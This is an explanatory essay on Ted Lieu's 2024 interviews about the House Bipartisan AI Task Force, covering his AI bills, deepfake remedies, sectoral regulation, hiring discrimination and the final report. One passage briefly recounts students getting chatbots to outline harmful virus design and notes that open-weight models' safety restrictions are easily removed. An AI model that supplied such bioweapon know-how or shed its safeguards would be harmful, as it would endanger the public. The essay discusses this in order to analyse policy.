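# Ted Lieu's 2024 interviews on the House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence

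## Ted Lieu, the task force and Lieu's views on AI before 2024

The House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 24 members of the US House of Representatives, 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, who spent most of 2024 working out what Congress should do about AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The group released its final report on 17 December 2024. In the months before that, Lieu gave a series of interviews about how Congress should regulate AI, how quickly and in what order. He had been making proposals about AI since January 2023, and some of what he said as co-chair is hard to reconcile with them.

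Lieu was three when his parents moved from Taiwan to the United States. They settled in Cleveland, Ohio, where they sold gifts at flea markets and eventually ran six shops. He studied computer science at Stanford and law at Georgetown, and served in the Air Force as a military lawyer. He sat on the Torrance city council and spent nine years in California's legislature before entering the House in 2015, as Selvin (2023) recounts in *Congressman Ted Lieu*. By 2023 he was vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, a party leadership post. TIME counted him as one of three members of Congress, out of 535, with a computer science degree, while Selvin counted four. The scarcity of such degrees in Congress largely explains why reporters kept calling Lieu's office with questions about AI.

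Lieu's first moves on AI were partly for show. He opened *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (2023), an opinion piece for the New York Times, with a paragraph about autonomous weapons roaming the streets, then disclosed that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had written it. Three days later he introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had also drafted. According to *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by his office, the prompt told the chatbot that it was Congressman Ted Lieu and asked for a resolution "generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI". Lieu told TIME that the text needed no editing. The resolution would have had no practical effect. Its four preambles describe AI as promising and fast-moving, and its one operative sentence expresses the House's support for "Congress focusing on AI" so that the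 technology is safe and ethical and its benefits reach many people.

### How the task force came about

Congress discussed AI throughout 2023 but passed very little legislation on it. In the Senate, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, convened forums at which technology executives briefed senators in private. The early plan was for an omnibus bill, a single law covering AI as a whole. The Washington Times (2024) reported that by February 2024 senators had scaled this back in favour of smaller bills on separate aspects of AI.

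Legislating was harder in the House, which voted its Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, out of office on 3 October 2023. Legislative work nearly stopped while Republicans looked for a successor. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Congressional AI Caucus, an informal group of members interested in AI, had hoped two or three AI bills would pass before the end of the year. Two weeks after the vote, he described everything as "slowed down to stop", the government-technology news site MeriTalk reported.

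In January 2024, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission declared calls with AI-generated voices illegal. Congress had no comparable response. Reuters reported in *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024) that efforts to legislate had stalled despite a year of high-level forums and proposals.

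On 20 February 2024 the new Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the task force and named twelve members each. The members came from relevant committees, including Judiciary, Intelligence, Energy and Commerce, and Science. Among the Democrats were Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Beyer and Anna Eshoo, the last two of whom had sponsored AI bills with Lieu. The Republicans included Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in AI, Darrell Issa and Kat Cammack. The Office of the Speaker of the House (2024) said the task force would consult the committees and write a comprehensive report with "guiding principles, forward-looking recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals". The report would also consider "guardrails", lawmakers' usual word for legal limits on how companies and others build or use AI.

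The task force could recommend laws but not pass them, which is normal for House task forces. In *The Use of Task Forces in the House*, written for the Congressional Research Service, Oleszek (1999) described them as informal bodies that party leaders create, often for problems that fall under several committees. The standing committees keep their own role in making law. Any bill that came out of the AI task force's work would still need to pass the House and Senate and go to the president.

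Early accounts differed on whether the task force would write legislation. Five days before the launch, Obernolte told Axios (2024) that the group would write a regulatory framework and agree it with the Senate: "We will create legislation, we will introduce it". At the launch, GZERO Media reported in *House launches bipartisan AI task force* that the group would not write legislation, and the official announcement promised only a report. Obernolte was more accurate about the timetable, expecting "the work of years and years" and adding, "I think we're behind." Lieu similarly said at the launch that the job would not be "an easy or quick or one-time task".

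In the Los Angeles Times, Lieu (2025) urged Congress to turn the task force into a select committee, which could put witnesses under oath, hold public hearings and employ its own staff. The task force appears to have lacked these powers.

### The ocean and the lake

Lieu gave the fullest account of his views at two events in September 2023, one at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and one that the Washington Post hosted. At both he asked the audience to picture two bodies of water. Most AI belongs to a large ocean that lawmakers can ignore. If the AI in a smart toaster prefers bagels to rye, he said at the first event, "we don't care". The AI that might need regulation is a small lake, and he divided the lake into three groups by the kind of harm. (He was still using the same three in a talk of November 2025, Ted Lieu's office reported in *Rep Lieu TEDx Talk* (2025).)

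The first group is AI that could destroy the world. Lieu's main example, in the transcript of the Brookings Institution's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), was a weapon system that launches a nuclear missile on its own. He also cited pandemics. Building a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, but companies already make viruses to order, and Lieu worried that a chatbot could supply the missing know-how. He described an exercise by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose students asked chatbots how to design a harmful virus and, by Lieu's account, had a way to do it after about an hour. In May 2023, Lieu had signed the one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

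The next category is AI that can kill an individual but will not end the world. It includes self-driving cars, planes and trains. Unlike a phone, a self-driving car may be moving at 50 miles an hour when it malfunctions, and such cars had already killed people.

The last group is AI that harms society without killing anyone, and Lieu called it the hardest. His examples were algorithms that discriminate when they score credit or sort job applicants, and facial recognition, which was less accurate for people with darker skin. He argued that if police forces across the country adopted facial recognition without limits, they would misidentify minorities more often, violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

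For much of this, Lieu preferred regulators to statutes. At the Washington Post event he called for "more AI trained regulators" who understood how the technology behaves in their own sector, MeriTalk reported. At Brookings he said his facial recognition bill had taken more than two years of work with interested parties just to write, and at that rate Congress could never pass a separate law for every harmful use of AI. He argued that regulators work on their subject every day and can correct their own mistakes, while fixing a statute takes another act of Congress.

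Lieu did not say which regulators. He called himself "agnostic" between creating a single AI agency, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, and giving perhaps eight existing agencies more power over AI in their own fields. The second option is close to sectoral regulation, in which each agency oversees AI in the field it already regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, would regulate AI in the cockpit.

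Lieu wanted the regulators at both the state and federal levels. State and federal rules can conflict, and Congress can resolve the conflict through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. For example, if Congress set one national standard for self-driving cars and barred states from adding to it, a stricter California rule would no longer be enforceable.

The case for regulators is a good one, but it is an odd foundation for the long series of small AI bills that Lieu recommended in 2024. At Brookings, he called it "impossible" for Congress to keep passing individual laws on every harmful application. A remark he made to TIME that August partly reconciles the two positions. He said it was early days, "but that doesn't mean we can't legislate on certain discrete problems". On this view, Congress legislates on the few harms it can define clearly, and agencies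 deal with the many others. Lieu left vague how many discrete problems there are and who decides.

Lieu was more cautious about when to regulate AI than his reputation suggested. The opening paragraph of his January article, which ChatGPT wrote, included the line "the time to act is now". But in September he told the Washington Post audience that a law could come too late but "can also be too early". He said that if he were asked to regulate AI the next week, he would not know how to define it. He also wanted to see which of the predicted harms occurred, since perhaps none would, or perhaps three would, along with a huge one that nobody had thought of. He was wary of rules that would slow American companies while other countries went without them.

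Waiting to see is a sensible policy for biased hiring software, where early cases do limited damage and regulators can learn from them, but a poor one for the first group, where the first case might be catastrophic. Lieu did not put it in these terms at either event, but his bills follow the distinction fairly closely.

Lieu left two further questions open. The moderator at Brookings, the economist Anton Korinek, asked whether companies should have to register their most advanced systems with the government. Lieu doubted that anyone would learn much from this, since training ChatGPT had taken about 25,000 expensive Nvidia chips and everybody knew who was able to do it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar on the panel that followed, disagreed. Under the registration she proposed, a company would have to disclose its training data, the model's size and capabilities, and the tests it had run,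 and the government could withdraw the registration if the company misbehaved. Hadfield's argument seems stronger, since the government could know who builds the largest models without knowing what they have built. The other question concerned models such as Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download and whose safety restrictions users could remove fairly easily. Lieu asked whether the government should allow that, and said that he was still collecting opinions.

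At the Washington Post event, Lieu praised the Senate for taking up AI but complained that the public had "no idea what these tech titans told U.S. senators behind closed doors". He said any AI legislation had to be transparent. When he later argued for a select committee, he said it would allow public hearings, among other things.

### Two bills from 2023

Lieu proposed a commission to address the problem of secrecy and Congress's ignorance about AI. He had said in February 2023 that many of his colleagues did not really understand what AI could do, MeriTalk reported. On 20 June he introduced the *National AI Commission Act* (2023) with Eshoo and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, took up the Senate version.

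The bill would have created a commission of 20 people, ten chosen by each party. The four party leaders in Congress would name three each and the president eight, four of them from lists that the opposing party's leaders supplied. Members would come from computer science, civil society, industry and labour, or government, and no one background could hold a majority. They would owe Congress and the president three reports:

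- an interim report within six months of the last appointment, with proposals for anything urgent;
- a final report six months later, setting out a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework";
- a follow-up a year after that, with corrections.

The commission was also to sort AI applications by risk, from unacceptable to minimal, and to advise on whether the country needed a new agency for powerful general-purpose systems. A clause near the top stated that the commission's work should not stop Congress from legislating in the meantime.

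In the announcement by Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023), Lieu argued for the commission by acknowledging how much members of Congress "don't know about AI", and said it would show the public what its advice rested on. The supporters quoted there range from the consumer group Public Citizen to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, which suggests that the bill committed no one to much. Sarah T. Roberts, a UCLA professor who studies AI, also backed it, but told Selvin that it was "so late in the game" and that the panel might be too beholden to industry. Lieu promised at Brookings that people would know whom the commission had talked to and what information it had relied upon, but the bill does not require open meetings or published evidence. It also gives the commission no power to compel testimony.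 If a witness refused, the commission could only notify the relevant committees of Congress and "appropriate investigative authorities".

The other, much narrower bill was the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, which Lieu, Beyer and Buck introduced in the House on 26 April 2023. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the Senate companion. The bill would bar federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, without "meaningful human control". It uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system, which is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Meaningful human control requires a person to control which targets the system selects and engages, and the time, place and manner of its use.

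The bill largely matched existing American policy. Its findings quote the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Ted Lieu's office explained that the statute would guard against "any future change in policy". A later administration could rewrite a policy document on its own but would need Congress to repeal a law. Lieu could define this harm in a few lines, without creating an agency or consulting industry, and waiting for evidence of it would have been absurd.

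The commission bill never left the House Science Committee, to which the House referred it on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's entry for the *National AI Commission Act* (2023). The nuclear bill never left the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees.

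## The spring 2024 interviews: many small bills, with deepfakes first

Just over two weeks after the launch, Lieu and Obernolte explained their plans together in *House AI task force leaders take long view on regulating the tools* (2024), published in The Washington Post's Technology 202 newsletter on 7 March. "We don't envision a 5,000 page bill that deals with 57 topics," Lieu said. He predicted "a multiyear process" and multiple bills on different aspects of AI. Both men said Congress could act on narrower problems, including AI-generated election content, before the report came out.

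Obernolte had been making the same case all week. On 5 March, at an event on Capitol Hill, he predicted "a bunch of bills every year for the next 10 years", MeriTalk reported. Schumer had promised in June 2023 that the Senate would act in "months" rather than "years", and some House members worried that their chamber was missing the debate. Obernolte told The Washington Post that the House would "chip away at this over the next several years" and that he saw no conflict with the Senate's work. Nine months after Schumer's promise, the Senate group had not published any proposals either.

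### The case for small bills

The full argument for the incremental approach is easy to piece together from what the two men said that week, though neither gave it all in one place.

The first argument for many small bills is that a law has to define what it regulates, and AI keeps changing. As a warning, Obernolte cited the European Union's AI Act, an omnibus law that the European Parliament approved six days after the interview. He said the Europeans had "had to rewrite that bill several times as the face of AI has changed". This is broadly right. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models.

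Obernolte separated the short-term harms of AI from the medium- and long-term ones. He argued that Congress understands the short-term harms well enough to act and has "more runway" on the others. A single law would force Congress either to guess at the later harms now or to leave the near ones alone until it understood them all.

Obernolte also called regulating for its own sake "a fool's errand" and said regulation should aim to reduce harm to consumers and society. When a bill targets one harm, people can at least check later whether that harm went down.

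Finally, small bills suit a divided Congress, though neither leader put it this way. Members who disagree about algorithmic bias can still vote together against fake recordings of candidates. In an omnibus bill, disagreement over the most contentious chapter can defeat the rest.

For most other uses of AI, Obernolte leaned towards sectoral regulation. He described a choice between building a new bureaucracy, as he said the EU was doing, and giving existing regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration the testing protocols and resources they need. Six months earlier, Lieu had called himself agnostic on that choice.

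The European comparison is weaker than Obernolte made it sound. He spoke of "a 3,000-page bill", but the Act runs to 144 pages in the EU's official journal. The European Commission can also amend the Act's list of high-risk uses without new legislation, which gives it some of the flexibility Obernolte wanted. In *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, made a broader version of the comparison. He argued that the piecemeal American approach to the internet since the 1990s is why 19 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies are American and only one is European. He called this a natural experiment, but the United States also had deeper capital markets and a huge home market with one main language, so the company count can't isolate the effect of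 regulation.

The incremental approach, with annual AI bills for ten years, is also hard to reconcile with Obernolte's wish for durable law. Elkind (2024), in *House AI task force chair signals push for legislative measures*, reported his view that Congress should pass laws on the short-term threats that year. In the same interview, Obernolte told Fox News that the "number one goal" for any AI law was durability, because companies would not invest hundreds of millions of dollars in training a model if the rules might change with every shift in political power. Even if each bill were durable within its own subject, a company building a general-purpose model would have to comply with all of them.

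### What if Congress passes nothing?

The approach's main weakness is that it only works if Congress keeps passing bills, and by May Lieu did not sound as if he expected that. "It's been very chaotic," he told Variety. "We're just trying to stop stupid stuff." *AI Road Map Shows Fog Ahead* (Maddaus, 2024) reports that he attributed the difficulty to Republican control of the House. Lieu had used the last phrase in a UCLA Blueprint profile (2023) to describe the work of a minority party, such as preventing a default on the federal debt. It fits that role better than it fits a plan for a decade of lawmaking.

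Lieu still told Variety that Congress would "likely pass some sort of law to provide rules of the road", while adding that it was hard to know what the law would look like. (The Variety article is among the coverage listed on Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *In the News* page for February to October 2024, which shows no television or radio interview about the task force. The list omits the Post interview too, so it is not complete.)

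Republican control of the House cannot be the whole explanation, since the Senate had a Democratic majority and was not passing AI laws either. In April, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three other senators proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models. In June, Romney said Congress was unlikely to pass the proposal that year "because we move as slow as molasses", especially in an election year, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024).

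The risk of passing many small bills is that Congress will address the easy harms first and then stall before it reaches the hard ones, and Obernolte had put the long-term harms last. This risk is not much of an argument for an omnibus bill, because a Congress that cannot pass small bills will probably not pass a 5,000-page one.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the think tank Center for a New American Security, argued in a report that Roll Call cited that Congress should build a framework for the most capable AI systems in advance, because AI moves faster than lawmakers do. Waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late". Obernolte took the pace of AI as a reason to avoid broad early rules, since they would go out of date. Whether Congress should act early depends on whether the first harm could be catastrophic, the same issue that Lieu's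 wait-and-see remarks raised in 2023.

Lieu had a partial answer to one catastrophic risk. His bill on nuclear launches had not advanced on its own, so he and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat on the task force, pursued a similar requirement through the defence policy bill. In May, the House Armed Services Committee advanced the defence bill with a provision requiring a human in the loop for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Congress passes a defence bill every year, which makes it a good vehicle for small AI measures. It suits military subjects best, though, and a rule on insurers' algorithms seems less likely to become law that way.

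Lieu had much less to offer on chemical and biological weapons. He told Roll Call in June that the task force was looking at chatbots that give out instructions for them, but that preventing this could get "very complicated". "We're still gathering data", he said. He had said the same to Variety about AI in general. Lieu had been describing the biological version of this danger since at least September 2023. Others had already put forward solutions. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing advanced models in August 2023, while IBM opposed licensing and wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm. Lieu did not say in the Roll Call interview which he preferred.

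### Equal numbers and closed doors

The task force had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so neither party could outvote the other. Its members also came from many committees. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the task force who programmed neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, hoped this would help it move policies that fell between committees. He had once counted seven congressional committees that claimed some part of information technology. "Which means we have no committees," he said in TIME's *How a New Bipartisan Task Force Is Thinking About Artificial Intelligence*, because none had members and staff working on the subject full time.

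Members of the AI caucus had met once a month to discuss AI while "no legislation was really moving", Beyer recalled in Federal News Network's *New Congressional task force looks to make sure it's not left behind*. The task force met more often, 25 times in 2024 according to The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI* (2025).

Obernolte and Lieu told The Washington Post that they planned both public and private sessions. Obernolte wanted some hearings in the traditional format, for transparency, and others closed so that no member would hold back a question that "could come off as ignorant". Thierer, who spoke at one of the closed sessions, told Frazier and colleagues that members often sat for several hours to listen and debate. He found this unusual for Congress, and the discussion more detailed than he was used to.

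This is a reasonable defence of privacy, because politicians who expect a clip of their question to circulate online will ask a safer one. But it is a strange reason for Obernolte to give. Two days earlier he had said that "the purpose of the task force is not education", since the caucus had already spent a year on that and done a pretty good job.

It also fits awkwardly with Lieu's complaint in 2023 that the public had no idea what technology executives told senators in private. The Post interview includes no response from Lieu on this point. The two positions are compatible if the public hearings covered the same topics, or if the task force kept members' questions private and published what the witnesses told them. Obernolte's reason explains why the person asking a question should be protected, but not why the answer from a company or a lobbyist should be secret.

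### What eight members agreed on

TIME interviewed eight of the 24 members before the task force's first meeting. All eight were worried about deepfakes in elections, the only concern they all shared. Several raised hiring software, bias, health care and privacy, and several mentioned the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power.

The members disagreed about existential risk, but not along party lines. Beyer, a Democrat, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, wanted the task force to spend some time on it. Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore, since events with such odds do happen. Jacobs thought that attention to "that big risk" was distracting Congress from harms AI was already causing, and that good rules for the smaller problems would also protect against the large one.

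Jacobs's second claim seems doubtful, because a rule against biased hiring software would do nothing about engineered viruses. Her first claim is about attention, which is scarce in Congress, but she still worked with Lieu on nuclear launches a few months later.

The survey of eight task force members helps explain why deepfakes came first. Everyone surveyed feared them, the election was eight months away, and voters had heard of the Biden robocall. The survey was taken before the members had done any work together, though, and it does not establish what the other sixteen thought.

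### Remedies for deepfakes

The most direct remedy is a ban. Obernolte told The Washington Post that "no one should be allowed to impersonate a candidate with AI" and expected broad agreement. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, told Variety that deepfakes were "some of the lowest-hanging fruit". Even so, Maddaus found resistance to a bill, supported by the actors' union, against unauthorised deepfakes. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major film studios, argued that filmmakers have a First Amendment right to re-create public figures in fiction. A ban on faking candidates would raise a similar problem for satire, and courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind.

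#### Heavier penalties

Lieu's own suggestion in March avoided much of this problem. He proposed a penalty enhancement, which is a heavier fine or sentence for committing an existing offence with AI. His example was using AI to imitate a voice and defraud somebody. Fraud is already a crime and the First Amendment does not protect it, so Congress would not need to decide which deepfakes are acceptable.

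In November he and Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, turned the idea into a bill. U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2024) covers mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering. Lieu argued that higher penalties would deter people from abusing AI. The maximum fine for ordinary mail or wire fraud was $250,000, according to MeriTalk's *House Bill Would Boost Penalties for AI-Driven Fraud*, and the bill would raise it to $1 million when the offender used AI.

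The bill is milder than the idea Lieu described in March, when he talked about steeper fines or jail time. It raises the fines for mail, wire and bank fraud committed with AI but keeps the existing maximum prison terms, which are 20 years for mail and wire fraud and 30 for bank fraud. It is hard to believe that a larger fine would deter a scammer already willing to risk 20 years in prison, particularly one who works from abroad and does not expect to be caught.

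The wording has problems too. The higher fine applies to any fraud committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence", which could include someone who used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email. The bill also doubles the maximum fine, to $2 million, for mail and wire fraud that affects banks or disaster aid, whether or not anyone used AI.

Most importantly, it would not have applied to the New Hampshire robocall. Wire fraud is a scheme to take money or property, and whoever imitated Biden was trying to keep people from voting. The Federal Communications Commission applied a 1991 telephone law to such calls.

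#### Labels on political advertisements

A second remedy is to make campaigns disclose when an advertisement uses AI. On 15 May the Senate Rules Committee advanced a bill to require this, along with one to restrict deepfakes of candidates and another on voluntary guidelines for election offices, The Washington Times reported. Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the committee, said in a statement carried by Vote Smart that lawmakers would "work to ban deceptive deepfakes", but that voters also needed to know when an ordinary advertisement had been made with AI.

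Disclosure rules suit campaigns, which are easy to identify, have lawyers, and must already say who paid for an advertisement. The rules do very little about anonymous fakes, because the people who make them will not label them. They may even make these fakes slightly more convincing, if voters come to assume that anything without a label is real.

#### Marking what is genuine

Obernolte had made this objection to labels on AI content in general. In Washington AI Network's *House AI Caucus Vice Chair Rep. Jay Obernolte and Rep. Kevin Mullin* (2024), he said a rule requiring them would be "very misleading" because everyone would obey it except the people who wanted to deceive. He proposed marking authentic content instead.

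In the usual version of this scheme, a camera or publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to a file. The viewer's software checks the signature, and the check fails if anyone has altered the file since. A campaign could sign its own videos, and a fake would lack the signature. The scheme has an advantage over labels on AI content because it doesn't rely on the faker's honesty.

The scheme only becomes useful once most genuine material carries a signature, which requires camera makers, news organisations and social media companies to adopt the same standard. Until then a missing signature means almost nothing, because a real recording from a bystander's old phone would lack one too. A signature also shows only where a file came from, not whether it presents events honestly. And an ordinary phone call, like the one New Hampshire voters received, gives the voter no file to check.

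#### Telling people not to believe what they see

The last remedy needs no legislation. Lieu thought the best answer to deepfakes in the 2024 elections was to urge everyone "to not trust what they see", according to the undated show notes for a podcast episode, *Just Trying to Stop Stupid Stuff ft. Congressman Ted Lieu*. The notes mention an honour he received in September 2023 and treat the election as still to come, but do not mention the task force, so he may well have recorded the episode before February 2024.

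Scepticism is the only one of these measures that could have helped a New Hampshire voter during the call. A voter who wonders why the president is asking Democrats to stay at home might ring the local party to check. But that doubt depends on the message seeming strange, not the voice. A guest on the radio programme Science Friday said that people will not recognise a cloned voice as AI and do only a little better than chance with fakes overall. Detection software is not dependable either. Brian Bothwell of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, called detection "a constant cat-and-mouse game" in GAO's *Combating Deepfakes* (2024).

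General distrust is also harmful. If voters learn to doubt every recording, a politician caught on tape can say the tape is fake, and some voters will believe the claim. Lieu's advice works better alongside Obernolte's marks on authentic content, which would at least give sceptical people something to check.

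## September to December 2024: the Axios interview and the final report

On 10 September 2024, about seven months into the task force's work, a reporter at an Axios event asked Lieu what it had accomplished. In the edited excerpt that Axios published, Lieu pointed to its hearings, which he said had been "very bipartisan", with insightful questions from members and "fantastic" witnesses. He was probably using the word "hearings" loosely, since he later cited the power to hold public hearings as one reason for wanting a select committee.

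The House itself was the obstacle to AI legislation, as some Republicans were threatening another government shutdown and "just keeping the lights on" had been hard. When the reporter said that Republican leaders had discouraged nearly all AI legislation, Lieu replied that only one of them had made such statements and that the others' views were unclear. "Everything seems impossible until it happens," he said. In May he had predicted that Congress would probably pass some sort of AI law, but by September he would say only that "we'll see what happens at the end of this year".

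Lieu still expected the report to include bills. He and his colleagues were deciding that month which bills and areas of AI to include, and the resulting list would guide the next year's work.

Lieu's answer on jobs was thin. Asked whether the government should smooth the transition for workers, he said the fundamentals had not changed and that public policy has the most impact on people between birth and the age of five. He also wanted to invest in education and in "teaching people how to think". This may be good policy, but a child who was five in 2024 will not finish high school until about 2037, so focusing on early childhood does little to help current workers through the transition.

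### Who owns the particle accelerators?

Lieu was more persuasive on research. He asked the audience to imagine a physicist doing cutting-edge work who discovers that five private companies own every particle accelerator. He said people would probably see that as a problem, and that AI was already in that situation because a handful of companies own the computing power that advanced work requires. He added that companies would do little research on AI safety because it "just doesn't make a lot of money".

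The CREATE AI Act would permanently establish the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and software aimed mainly at researchers and students. The arrangement would be similar to the one for large physics accelerators, most of which governments pay for and scientists compete to use by submitting proposals. The National Science Foundation had started a pilot version of the resource in January 2024. Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* reported that Don Beyer, one of the Act's sponsors, later called the bill "wildly bipartisan" in an interview with GovExec.

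The analogy is good but not exact. Researchers can rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so the obstacle is usually price, whereas Lieu's physicist might be refused access altogether. The pilot also relied partly on computing donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, so it wasn't fully independent of the industry. And a public accelerator can be the most powerful in the world, while nobody was proposing a public AI cluster to match the largest private ones. With a modest public resource, a university could test safety methods on small and medium-sized models, but nobody outside the companies could study problems that appear only in the largest.

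Lieu's claim about safety research is a little too strong, since the leading AI companies did employ safety researchers in 2024. A company has good reason to stop its own chatbot from embarrassing it, but much less reason to pay for research that mainly helps its competitors or might show that its next product should be delayed. Public money would matter most for that kind of research.

### Two routes on hiring discrimination

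The reporter also asked whether Congress needed new laws against discrimination by hiring software, or whether enforcing existing law would be enough. Lieu described two options without choosing between them. Congress could fit AI into the employment law "built up over many years", or it could pass a new law under which "you cannot deploy this system if it doesn't meet certain checks or balances".

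To see how they differ, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a sales job, and the company's screening software passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women.

The first route is through Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces. Nobody has to prove that the company meant to discriminate. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a pass rate below 80% of the other group's generally counts as evidence that a test puts a group at a disadvantage. Here the women's rate is 40/60, or 67%, of the men's. The company must then show that the software measures something the job requires. Even if it does, the women can win by identifying an equally good method that excludes fewer of them and that the company refused to adopt.

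All of this happens after the company has rejected 60 women. Each has 180 days to file a charge, or 300 in most states. She sees only her own rejection, not the pass rates, and may not know that software was involved. The process is also slow. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, in February 2023, and it took until July 2024 for a federal judge to rule that the main claims could go ahead.

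Under the second route, the software's maker or an outside auditor does the same arithmetic before anyone applies, by running the software on sample applications. If the law borrowed the 80% threshold, the tool would fail, and no company could use it until at least 48 women passed for every 60 men. The maker would have to change what the tool measures, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different passing scores by sex. If the sample resembled the real applicants, the company would never have rejected anyone based on the faulty version.

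The second route therefore protects applicants better in this case, but a fixed threshold is crude. A tool that passes 48 women and 60 men would be approved despite the sizeable gap. A heavy-lifting test might fail the check even though the job requires lifting and existing law would allow the test. Congress could exempt such tests, but then someone would have to judge what each job requires before each tool went on sale. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have an independent auditor calculate these ratios every year and to publish them, but the city sets no passing mark.

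The first route is the simplest form of sectoral regulation. The employment commission handles hiring, and if the same company sold software for scoring loan applications, financial regulators would handle that under a different statute. The second route could also be sectoral, with the commission running the checks, or it could cut across sectors. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill by task force member Yvette Clarke, takes the cross-sector approach and would require companies to report assessments of bias to the Federal Trade Commission.

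Lieu seems to have wanted both checks before deployment and enforcement of existing law. In *The Intersection of AI, Law, and National Security*, an undated episode of the podcast Passing Judgment from before the 2024 election, he stressed auditing, validation and testing, as well as the use of existing law against discriminatory hiring. He told the Axios audience that companies buying AI should ask the seller what testing it had done and what happens if things go wrong. Existing law gives employers a reason to ask, because an audit costs less than losing a lawsuit, but that reason weakens if the law isn't enforced. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results rather than intent, like the example above. A check before deployment would be harder for a president to stop, though an agency could still run it badly.

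### What the task force agreed on

The task force released its final report on 17 December. The members had adopted the recommendations unanimously, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases 'Blueprint' for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) reported that they had met more than 100 experts.

Some sources give the report's length as 253 pages and others as 273, probably because only the larger figure includes the front matter. The task force counted 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) gives 85 recommendations, which appears to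 be a miscount.

The report opens with seven principles for Congress:

- work out whether an AI issue is really new;
- promote innovation;
- protect against risks and harms;
- help the government use AI;
- keep regulation sectoral;
- take an incremental approach;
- keep humans at the centre of AI policy.

Obernolte had argued for the fifth and sixth in March, and Lieu had agreed with the sixth. The first helps determine when new law is needed. If a harm is old and AI only makes it easier, as with fraud or biased hiring, the natural response is to apply or adjust existing law. Lieu's bill on AI fraud, introduced a month earlier, follows this pattern. New law is for risks that are "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist".

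The chapters cover government use of AI, preemption, privacy, national security, research, civil rights, education and work, intellectual property, content authenticity, open and closed systems, energy, small business, agriculture, health care and financial services. They cover the three groups of harms Lieu described in 2023 unevenly. Several chapters deal with AI that harms society without killing anyone, but none is devoted to self-driving cars, Lieu's main example of AI that can kill an individual, or to catastrophic risk, although the national security chapter covers military AI.

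The task force members proposed no single remedy for synthetic content, meaning material made or altered with AI. Kudrin and colleagues summarise the chapter as calling for a response that combines public media literacy with technical tools, respects the First Amendment and addresses demonstrable harms rather than speculative ones. This is close to what Lieu recommended on the podcast, which was scepticism, industry schemes for authenticating content and disclosure rules. NOTUS probably overstated the text when it reported that the task force had recommended a national system of identity verification to counter deepfakes. Bill Foster championed such a system at the press conference, but a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, which would be unlikely to welcome one, praised the report as "appropriately cautious" on digital identity.

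The final report did not propose a ban on impersonating candidates, although Obernolte had expected in March that one would win broad agreement. The task force proposed little to address fake election content, which is odd given the worry about it in the spring, though the election was over by December.

The report sets out ways for Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. Congress could impose uniform rules, bar states from acting for a period, set a floor that states may exceed, or set a ceiling on how far they may go. The members did not choose among these options. They acknowledged that states can experiment and tailor their laws, and recommended a study of the federal and state rules that apply in different sectors. The question was already pressing because Colorado had passed a law in May aimed at discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring.

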